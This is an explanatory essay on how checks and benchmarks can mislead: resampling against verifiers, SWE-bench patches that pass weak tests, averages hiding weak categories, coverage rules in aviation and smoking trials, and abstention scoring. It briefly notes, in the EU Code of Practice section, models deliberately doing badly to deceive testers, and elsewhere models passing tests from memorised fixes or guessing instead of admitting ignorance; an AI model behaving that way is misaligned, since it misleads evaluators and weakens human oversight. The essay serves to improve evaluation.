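A reviewer can settle a dispute about a dose by finding the number in the transcript. To decide whether a note left out something important, the reviewer has to judge what the note should contain. If the reviewer is told to refute allegations whenever possible, most of those that depend on judgement will fail.

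Fox and colleagues showed how much the instruction matters by giving one of the two models 1,295 of the alleged errors again, with the same evidence. The model had upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction, but it upheld 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. For text under the wrong heading, the strict panel had upheld 4.3% of the allegations in this sample, while the model upheld 88.5% under the lenient instruction.

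It is less clear how many serious errors the strict panel wrongly dismissed. Two clinicians, working separately, saw 13 alleged errors that the panel had rated important but refuted, and they considered all 13 genuine. However, they accepted all but one of the 46 items they saw in those sittings, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. A review of 40 refuted omissions found that the panel had dismissed 65% as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another 25% because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The low figure for omissions therefore partly reflects trivial allegations.

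Authors fix the errors that reviewers find, so even a modest difference in how easy errors are to catch can build up over several rounds of review. Suppose a draft has ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and each round catches half of the remaining obvious errors and a tenth of the remaining subtle ones. After three rounds, about one obvious error and seven subtle ones remain. The draft has now passed more checks, but most of its remaining errors are the kind those checks tend to miss.

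### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing a check. If somebody checks twenty independent wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the answer that passed will think the chance of a wrong answer getting through was just 5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the check would have to let through only about one wrong answer in 390.

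AI developers often use this procedure deliberately and call it resampling. A model writes many answers to a problem, and a verifier picks one that passes. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied its limits in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct.

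Weaker models produced more false passes, so no number of retries could make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one was on its first attempt. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, however little each attempt cost.

An invented example shows why more attempts can make things worse. A model is given 100 problems. Each attempt has a 30% chance of being right on 50 of them and no chance on the other 50. Right answers always pass the check, wrong ones pass 5% of the time, and the model stops at the first answer that passes.

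| Maximum attempts per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 22% |
| 5 | 39 | 16 | 29% |
| 20 | 45 | 37 | 45% |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 55% |

Going from five attempts to twenty adds about six right answers and 21 wrong ones. After five attempts, the model has already solved nearly all the problems it can, so most of the extra attempts go to problems it can't solve.

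Later work has made these limits more precise. *ROC-n-reroll* (Florian Dorner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy of resampling on a given problem depends on how the verifier trades false passes against missed right answers. It also shows that results from a few attempts generally can't predict accuracy after many. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the common practice of choosing the highest-scoring of N answers. The results can get worse as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer that the scorer overrates. The paper introduces a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline.

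Trying many problems once each gives wrong answers many chances to pass a check, much as trying one problem many times does. Suppose a model solves 200 of 4,000 open problems, and its developer's check wrongly passes 2% of the other 3,800 attempts. The developer would announce 276 solutions, and 76 of them, or 28%, would be wrong. These figures are invented, not an estimate for OpenAI's release, where a Lean certificate should make a false pass much rarer. But for proofs without a certificate, readers need to know how many problems the model tried as well as how good the check was.

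A new check on the chosen answer helps because nobody selected the answer for passing it. If the new check is independent of the old one, a wrong answer again has only a 5% chance of passing. The second pass adds much less evidence if the same mistake gets past both checks, as often happened in Knight and Leveson's programs.

### What can a reader infer from silence?

A reader who sees only favourable results has to consider how the claimant chose them. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every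 head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

The same reasoning applies to the four missing checks in the ten-check example. Suppose a claimant who ran all four would show the results only if the claim passed every one. A sound claim would pass all four 81% of the time, and an unsound one 0.16% of the time. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the claim is sound, and sees six easy passes and no hard results, should then reach one of the following conclusions, depending on how likely the claimant is to have run the hard checks.

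| Chance that the claimant ran the hard checks | Probability that the claim is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 25% |

If there is a 50% chance that the claimant ran the four hard checks, their missing results almost cancel out the evidence from the six passes. Even if the claimant certainly ran them, the claim could still be sound, because a sound claim fails at least one of the four 19% of the time.

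In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that people should presume the worst about withheld results. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. They can prove it for free or stay silent, but they can't lie. If buyers assumed that goods without proof had an average quality of 50, every seller above 50 would provide proof. The remaining goods would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would provide proof too. This continues until only the worst sellers have no reason to provide proof.

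The argument depends on buyers being sure that the seller has the information. If they aren't sure, silence can hide bad news, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of the sellers in the example don't know their own quality. Sellers who know that theirs is below about 41 can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from the sellers who don't know. Doctors reading about antidepressants were in a worse position than these buyers, since most didn't know that the missing trials existed.

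Silence is also weaker evidence of poor quality when proof is costly. If proving quality costs the equivalent of 10 points, sellers with quality below 20 do better by staying silent, and a buyer who assumes they are all at zero will be too harsh. It may be just as harsh to assume the worst of a small laboratory that didn't run an expensive check. A company that already has the results usually doesn't deserve the same leniency, unless publishing them would expose something like private data.

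Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion, and in experiments they often don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), paid some participants to report a number or stay silent, and paid others to guess it. Participants with low numbers tended to stay silent. The guessers were not suspicious enough of this silence and guessed too high, so those who stayed silent benefited.

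Readers can sometimes find out why checks are missing by asking the claimant whether anyone ran them. If the claimant says nobody did, and the reader believes it, the probability in the example stays at 64%. If the claimant admits to having the results but won't show them, the reader should lower the probability towards 25%.

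## What happens when accepted claims face stronger checks?

Many accepted claims fail stronger checks, though how many depends on the check. The best-studied case is SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can repair software. Four groups re-examined code that had passed it and rejected between about 8% and roughly half. But a stronger check can also reject correct work, and anyone who looks for weaknesses in enough places will find some that aren't real.

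### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. SWE-bench applies the patch and runs two kinds of test:

- tests that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass
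- tests that passed before the fix and should still pass.

A patch that passes all of a task's tests counts as a solution. Most of the figures below concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks to build it and removed those with unsuitable tests or unclear descriptions.

SWE-bench's tests come from the developers' own fix, and developers write such tests to confirm that their patch works, not to catch every wrong patch someone else might write. In addition, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* If a patch breaks something elsewhere in the project, the tests that would fail may never run.

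### Four groups look again

Wang and colleagues ran those missing tests on 877 passing patches from three AI tools. They ran every test file in each project, once with the AI's patch and once with the developers' fix, and counted a patch as wrong if any test passed with the developers' fix but failed with the AI's. They ignored tests of coding style and repeated the decisive tests 20 times to remove any with unstable results. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. One wrong patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the result apparently no longer worked with the function that decodes it.

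The researchers then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. A language model wrote new tests to compare the AI's patch with the developers' fix, and found differences in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Assuming the errors are spread evenly, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

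In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests. Whenever a patch and the developers' fix gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 15.7% of the previously passing patches in Verified and 28.4% in Lite.

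SWE-bench also sometimes misread its test results. The program that reads the log was written for results that each fit on one line, so it could record a comment as the name of a test. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught. After both corrections, the top two entries on the Verified leaderboard, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

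The lead author of UTBoost later built much stronger tests with a different team. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, proceeded in two stages:

1. They identified the lines of code that the developers' fix could affect, and had a language model write tests to run any that the existing tests missed.
2. They had the model write mutants, in this case plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix that passed the existing tests. It then wrote new tests to reject them.

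The first stage exposed wrong patches on 198 tasks, and the mutants raised this to 251. In total, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

In March 2026, METR published a study that used people instead of tests to check AI-written patches. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge (accept) into a project, reviewed 296 patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench and decided whether they would merge each one. About 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

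METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and didn't say who had written any of the patches. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

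### A fault that only some passwords reveal

One task in the SWE-ABS study asked for a change in how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL, a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches left out this step and still passed the test.

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. The faulty patches work for any password stored as text, so repeating the test with a thousand other words would not expose the problem. Yu and colleagues added a test that includes a password stored as a number, which is enough to expose it.

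Some of the 25 patches may not have deserved to fail. The SWE-ABS paper's summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, and someone could argue that Django need not support them. But the developers' fix handles them, which suggests that the developers wanted Django to support them.

### Why the rates differ

The four groups used different checks on different patches, and they didn't all mean the same thing by a bad patch.

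| Study | What it rejected | Passing patches examined | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Patches that fail the project's existing tests | 877 from three tools | 7.8% |
| UTBoost, Verified | Patches that fail new tests | 584, on 26 tasks with inadequate tests | 15.7% |
| UTBoost, Lite | Patches that fail new tests | 599, on 23 tasks with inadequate tests | 28.4% |
| SWE-ABS | Patches that fail stronger new tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |
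| METR | Patches that maintainers would not merge | About 265 from five models | Roughly half, after adjustment |

The UTBoost percentages look high because they cover only tasks where the new tests had already exposed a problem. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 21 times as many of the same patches, so the difference comes entirely from the tests. In Mayo's terms, the SWE-ABS tests were a more severe check.

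METR's figure is the highest partly because its maintainers applied a higher standard. They could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or being badly written. A badly written patch may still fix the issue, so METR's result is weak evidence of how many patches are wrong, though it is better evidence of how many are ready to use.

The difference between passing tests and being ready to use can be large. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes if passing SWE-bench's tests counts as success, but only about 8 minutes if the maintainers have to approve the patch. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take a similar amount of time.

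METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The human patches in the comparison were the final, accepted versions. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems.

### Tests that reject correct work

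SWE-bench's tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. For example, the tests for one task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't specify. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

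OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found flaws in about 82, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks but only 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of all the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The 362 unaudited tasks may also contain flaws, but probably at a lower rate, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often fail, and models can fail a task because its test rejects correct patches.

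This choice of tasks also helps explain why OpenAI found tests that were too strict while the other groups found tests that were too weak. OpenAI looked at failures, the only place wrongly rejected patches can appear, while the others looked mainly at passes, where any wrongly accepted patches would be. METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the benchmark had rejected valid work on just one issue, but it hadn't chosen those patches at random.

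Tests that are too strict can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this setting in version 4.1 or 4.2, which suggests that it learned about the setting in training. A model that was equally able to fix the bug but hadn't learned about the setting would probably fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of the developers' fixes or the task descriptions from memory.

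Adding tests can make excessive strictness worse. Yu and colleagues checked their new SWE-ABS tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out the 53 tasks would leave 1,683 rejections, at least 15% of the passing patches. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. A few unfair tests therefore don't account for the problem of wrong patches, although the exact percentage depends on judgements about what each task required.

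### Where the benchmark stands

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was then 80.9%. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in doing so, because a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make rival models look better. But outside researchers had already shown that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches.

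A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which it had found fewer signs that models remembered the answers. When the SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores dropped by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

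Epoch AI's guide *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. High scores are now hard to interpret because some wrong patches pass, some correct patches fail, and some successes may come from memory.

### An average can hide a weak category

An overall score can also hide a weakness even if every test is flawless. Suppose a model is tested on ten equally large categories of questions and scores 100% in nine and 60% in the tenth, for an average of 96%. Someone who needs the model mainly for the tenth category will see it fail there ten times as often as the average suggests.

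A small test may not reveal the problem. If the test has three questions from each category, the model will answer all three from the weak category correctly 0.6³, or 22%, of the time, and score 30 out of 30.

A tester who suspects the tenth category needs six questions from it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a tester who draws questions at random from all ten categories needs 74.

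Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give an example with a real model in *Measurement Under Selection*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in documents with several linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions (64%) correctly. It was right 92.5% of the time when getting from a project to the code took one look-up, but only 35% of the time when it took three, so the 64% average doesn't describe either kind of question well. The researchers had deliberately included the longer searches, so they knew where to expect the weakness.

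### When first place depends on a few tasks

Averages can be equally misleading when people compare models. Suppose model A scores one point lower than model B in nine categories and 20 points higher in the tenth. A's average is 1.1 points higher, so it ranks first, even though B is better in nine of the ten categories.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers should not call a model "state-of-the-art" just because it has the best average. Readers are likely to assume that such a model is clearly better, wins on most tasks and would stay ahead if the set of tasks changed slightly. The paper tests each of these assumptions:

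- **Size of the lead:** The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks, must be above 0.2.
- **Consistency:** The model must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** It must be necessary to remove more than 20% of the tasks to erase the model's lead.

Model A fails all three checks. Its average lead is only about 0.17 standard deviations, it wins in 10% of the categories, and it falls behind when one category out of ten is removed.

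Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards that cover language, images, video, speech, tables and forecasting. On each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or among 14 models on the two forecasting leaderboards. A comparison is "fragile" if the model with the better average fails at least one test. About 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile. The share ranged from 39.47% on a leaderboard for MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, to 74.73% on one of the forecasting leaderboards, and was below half on four of the ten.

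These figures don't mean that half of all "state-of-the-art" claims are wrong, because most of the comparisons are between lower-ranked models, such as those in 14th and 15th place. Requiring a model to pass all three tests also makes more comparisons count as fragile than any single test would. On the MMLU leaderboard, however, fragile comparisons were most common among the top ten models, where people are most likely to make state-of-the-art claims.

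Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily help. Oh recalculated the MMLU results with as few as seven of the 57 subjects, and the share of fragile comparisons hardly changed. If two models are good at different things, a longer test will show the same mixed pattern more precisely. Oh therefore recommends more modest wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", and asks authors to report how often their model wins.

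An engineer who needs one model for many kinds of work may still reasonably choose the one with the best average. Oh accepts this and objects only when people treat the average as evidence of broad superiority.

### Weaknesses that aren't there

People who know that averages can hide weak categories may check every category and find weaknesses that don't exist. Suppose a model is equally good in 40 categories, and someone tests each for a weakness with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The category that looks worst will then get the most attention, even though it looks worse only by chance.

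The usual remedy is to separate discovery from confirmation. Researchers search one set of questions for weaknesses, write down exactly what they find, and test only those findings on a fresh set. A real weakness should appear again, while a chance result usually won't.

Repantis and colleagues built a procedure called JANUS around this idea. It starts with a fixed list of properties that a question may have, such as being long, and compares a model's error rates on questions with and without each one. To see how large a difference chance can produce, it shuffles the labels among the questions and measures the difference again. If the original difference stands out from the shuffled results, JANUS tests that property on questions the researchers had set aside. It reports a weakness or strength only if the difference there is in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

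The researchers measured how often this goes wrong by simulating audits in which no property had a real effect. They also simulated audits with one real difference of 15 percentage points. The table shows the results for three audits of different sizes.

| Audit | Properties tested | False finding after discovery | False finding after confirmation | Real 15-point difference confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
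| Linked tables | 10 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 3.8% |

Confirmation removed most of the false findings, but the procedure missed more than 90% of the real differences. These audits had only 115 to 160 questions, split between the two stages. For JANUS to confirm a real difference 80% of the time, the difference had to reach about 36 or 37 points for the two smaller lists of properties and 46 or 47 points for LongBench v2.

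JANUS confirmed the large weakness on long searches through linked tables. It confirmed nothing on MuSiQue and LongBench v2, two public benchmarks, but the simulations show that it could easily have missed a moderate weakness there, so the right verdict on such a weakness is "undetermined". JANUS also produced more false findings than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an older method that adjusts for the number of properties tested. With the same confirmation step, that method gave a false finding in only 1.4% to 1.6% of the simulated audits.

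Apparent strengths can disappear on fresh tasks too. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organizing an AI agent's work, running each one twice on each of 80 tasks. They used 40 tasks to choose the best method and look for kinds of task where that method's advantage weakened, and kept the other 40 to check those findings.

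With the model Qwen3-8B, a method that added planning and checking beat the basic method by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, a difference of three successes in 80 runs. On the other 40 tasks, it had no advantage, so a team that had stopped after the first half might have adopted a more complicated method without good reason.

Xu and colleagues had planned 20 specific claims for two models and confirmed none. For 14 of the claims, their procedure gave no verdict because the kind of task it had singled out changed too much when they resampled the data. They warn that 40 tasks give little chance of detecting differences large enough to matter in practice, so the study doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Running the same tasks more times would not substitute for adding new tasks, because the extra runs would repeat whatever is unusual about the original ones.

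### Repeating experiments in cancer research

Scientists can test published claims on a larger scale by repeating the experiments behind them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its final results in 2021, repeated experiments from influential laboratory studies. The median effect in the repeated experiments was 85% smaller than in the originals. Of the effects the team could judge by five criteria, 46% met most of them.

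As with the antidepressant trials, selective publication may have exaggerated some of the original results. But a failed repeat doesn't prove the original claim wrong, since the new experiment may have differed in an important way.

The project's team had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Many of the original papers didn't describe their methods in enough detail, and some authors didn't help when the team asked. The results therefore don't show how the claims in the other 30 papers would have done.

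## What should a coverage requirement say?

A coverage requirement should specify which checks a claim needs, how many must run, and what the verdict is if some are missing. People should settle all of this before seeing any results. In the ten-check example, a rule that all ten checks must run and at least nine must pass would accept 97% of sound claims and only 1.5% of unsound ones.

### Building the rule

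A coverage requirement starts with the exact wording of the claim, because that determines which checks the claim needs. If Kevin Weil had written only that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems, the team's three checks would have been enough. Narrowing a claim to what people have checked is a legitimate way to meet the requirement, as long as nobody repeats the broader claim.

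The next step is to list the ways the claim could be false and find a check for each. People who start from the checks they already have tend to leave out whatever is hard to check. *Smallest Trustworthy Verification*, a short guide to checking software changes, has a useful criterion for each check. An easy check is not trustworthy if it would pass despite the likely bug.

The finished list is the expected population, and someone has to settle it before the first check runs. Otherwise a claimant can decide that a check was irrelevant after the claim has failed it. When a check turns out to be faulty, the claimant should be free to remove it, but only by disclosing the removal and giving the reason.

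A coverage requirement should set a separate minimum for the hard checks as well as an overall minimum. If the rule requires only 60% of the ten checks, the six easy ones satisfy it. If it requires 80%, the claimant has to run at least two hard checks but can choose the two that the claim is most likely to pass. Requiring, for example, three of the four hard checks limits that choice. The rule should also name any check that nobody may skip. For Weil's claim, that would have been the search for earlier solutions.

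The rule also has to cover checks that crashed, ran out of time or gave no clear answer. A missing result should count as neither a pass nor a failure. If the ten-check claim needs nine passes, its six passes and four missing results leave it undetermined. People must also decide in advance what happens after an undetermined verdict, because if the claim goes ahead anyway, the verdict has the same effect as a pass. The repaired release gate described earlier blocks the release when the verdict is undetermined.

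Whoever reports the result should also publish the number of checks that should have run. "Six passed, none failed, four did not run" is only a few words longer than "100%", and it shows readers that four checks are missing.

Finally, someone should test the rule on a run in which no check executes, as Jeon recommends for release gates. They should also test it on claims known to be false, and one may not be enough. With only the six easy checks, a false claim would pass 53% of the time, so testing one would expose the problem only about half the time. With five false claims, at least one would pass 98% of the time. The test should also include some true claims, since a rule that never passes anything would do perfectly on the other tests.

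### Two rules for the ten checks

If only the six easy checks run, the rule "no failure among the checks that ran" passes 94% of sound claims (0.99⁶) and 53% of unsound ones (0.90⁶), as calculated earlier.

Under the second rule, all ten checks must run and at least nine must pass. A claim can meet this rule even if it fails one check, easy or hard.

| Result | Probability for a sound claim | Probability for an unsound claim |
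|---|---|---|
| All ten pass | 0.99⁶ × 0.95⁴ = 76.7% | 0.90⁶ × 0.20⁴ = 0.09% |
| Only one easy check fails | 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 4.6% | 6 × 0.10 × 0.90⁵ × 0.20⁴ = 0.06% |
| Only one hard check fails | 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ × 0.99⁶ = 16.1% | 4 × 0.80 × 0.20³ × 0.90⁶ = 1.36% |
| Total | 97% | 1.5% |

Passing the second rule has a likelihood ratio of about 65, compared with 1.8 for the first. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance of being sound should raise that to 88% if it passes the second rule, but only to 16% if it passes the first.

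The second rule also rejects slightly fewer sound claims, because it allows one failure. Requiring a claim to pass all ten checks would cut false passes from 1.5% to 0.09%, but it would reject 23% of sound claims. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass would do.

Requiring only some of the hard checks still helps a great deal. A requirement that the six easy checks and any two hard ones run without a failure passes only 2.1% of unsound claims, though it also rejects 15% of sound ones. These figures assume, as before, that the checks are independent and that the hard ones can detect the claim's weakness.

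### Stricter rules for riskier aircraft software

Aviation has required coverage for decades. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, engineers assign each program to one of five levels by how serious a failure would be, from Level A, where it could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, lists the coverage needed at each level.

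| Level | Coverage required |
|---|---|
| E | None |
| D | Every requirement |
| C | As for D, plus every statement in the code, the data and control links between components, and tests of abnormal conditions |
| B | As for C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
| A | As for B, plus every condition within each decision, and a check that the compiled program corresponds to the source code |

*Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* illustrates the differences with a program that sets Z to true if A is true, or if B and C are both true. One test in which A is true runs every statement. Adding a test in which A, B and C are all false covers both outcomes of the decision. At Level A, engineers must also show that each of A, B and C can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests.

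Suppose the programmer wrote "B or C" instead of "B and C". The faulty program would pass the first two tests. But to show that B matters on its own, engineers need a test in which only C is true. That test exposes the mistake, because the correct program leaves Z unchanged and the faulty one sets it to true.

Engineers write these tests from the software's requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. According to a report on the previous version of the standard, written for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, this measurement shows how complete the tests are and helps show that the software has no unintended functions. If no test reaches a line of code, either a test is missing or the line may do something nobody asked for.

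The denominator here is the code, so the list of things to cover grows whenever a programmer adds a line. But measuring the code can't reveal a feature the programmer forgot to write, so engineers also have to cover every requirement.

### Counting missing patients as smokers

Medical researchers fix their expected population when they assign patients to treatments. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they count every patient in their assigned group, even those who later stopped treatment. Otherwise, a drug's results would omit people who stopped taking it because it made them ill.

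Trials of ways to stop smoking have a standard rule for patients who can't be reached at the end of the trial. Under the Russell Standard, researchers count people as smokers if they can't find out whether they still smoke, except for those who have died or moved to an untraceable address. People who say they have stopped must confirm it with a biochemical test.

England's stop-smoking services use a clinical version of this standard, which also defines who belongs in the denominator. In NCSCT's *Assessing smoking cessation performance in NHS stop smoking services*, a "treated smoker" is someone who has set a firm quit date and had at least one treatment session by then, so people who attend only an assessment don't count.

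The definition can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 200 people attend an assessment and 150 become treated smokers. Staff later reach 100 of the 150 and find that 60 have stopped. The success rate is 60% of those reached, 40% of treated smokers if the 50 not reached are counted as still smoking, and 30% of everyone who attended an assessment. Services can be compared fairly on any of these rates if they all use the same one, but a smoker deciding whether to make an appointment may care most about the 30%.

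Counting missing people as smokers gives a cautious estimate of a single success rate, but it can exaggerate the difference between two treatments. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a new treatment and 100 to the usual one. They reach 90 in the first group and 60 in the second, and 30% of those reached in each group have stopped smoking. If the missing people count as smokers, the success rates are 27% and 18%, so the new treatment looks 50% more effective even though the quit rate was the same among the people reached in both groups.

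Researchers can check how much the rule for missing patients affects the results by trying other assumptions. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* tried this on two smoking-cessation trials and found that only extreme assumptions changed the results much. A fixed rule is still valuable because it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering way to handle missing patients afterwards, but they should also report the results under other assumptions.

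### Minimum conditions for testing AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets minimum conditions for testing the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways, and enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

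Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must consider four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

In these evaluations, a reassuring result usually means that the model could not do something dangerous, so weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. To make this less likely, Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's full abilities, and to be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. Testers must also minimize the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly.

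The testers need adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. For most risks and methods, the Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is better than ignoring the missing evaluation, but Appendix 3 doesn't specify how much uncertainty to allow for or when the lack of an outside evaluation should prevent a release.

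The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This makes sense for a minor variant of a model that testers have examined thoroughly. However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can qualify as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the absence of known problems is weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked hard for them.

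The Code is much less exact than DO-178C. Engineers can calculate whether their tests have run every statement in a program, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could be dangerous. The Code names the main categories and the conditions of testing, but it calls for sample sizes that are "large enough" without giving a number, so two companies could both follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

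### When a system declines to answer

Even if an evaluator asks an AI system every question, the system may answer only a few. If it declines the hard ones, it will make few mistakes, just as a claim tested only with easy checks will have few failures. Researchers who study this call the share of questions the system answers "coverage" and the share of those answers that are wrong "risk".

A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage. Researchers rank the questions by the system's confidence in its answers, then calculate the risk if it answers only the 10% it is most confident about, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. If its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, the risk rises as it answers more.

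Suppose a system gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of the last 30.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most confident 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| The most confident 70 | 59 | 11 | 16% |
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |

Such a test usually gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. The system then does best by answering every question, including the 30 it would probably get wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is one reason language models keep making things up. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual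 errors.

### A penalty for wrong answers

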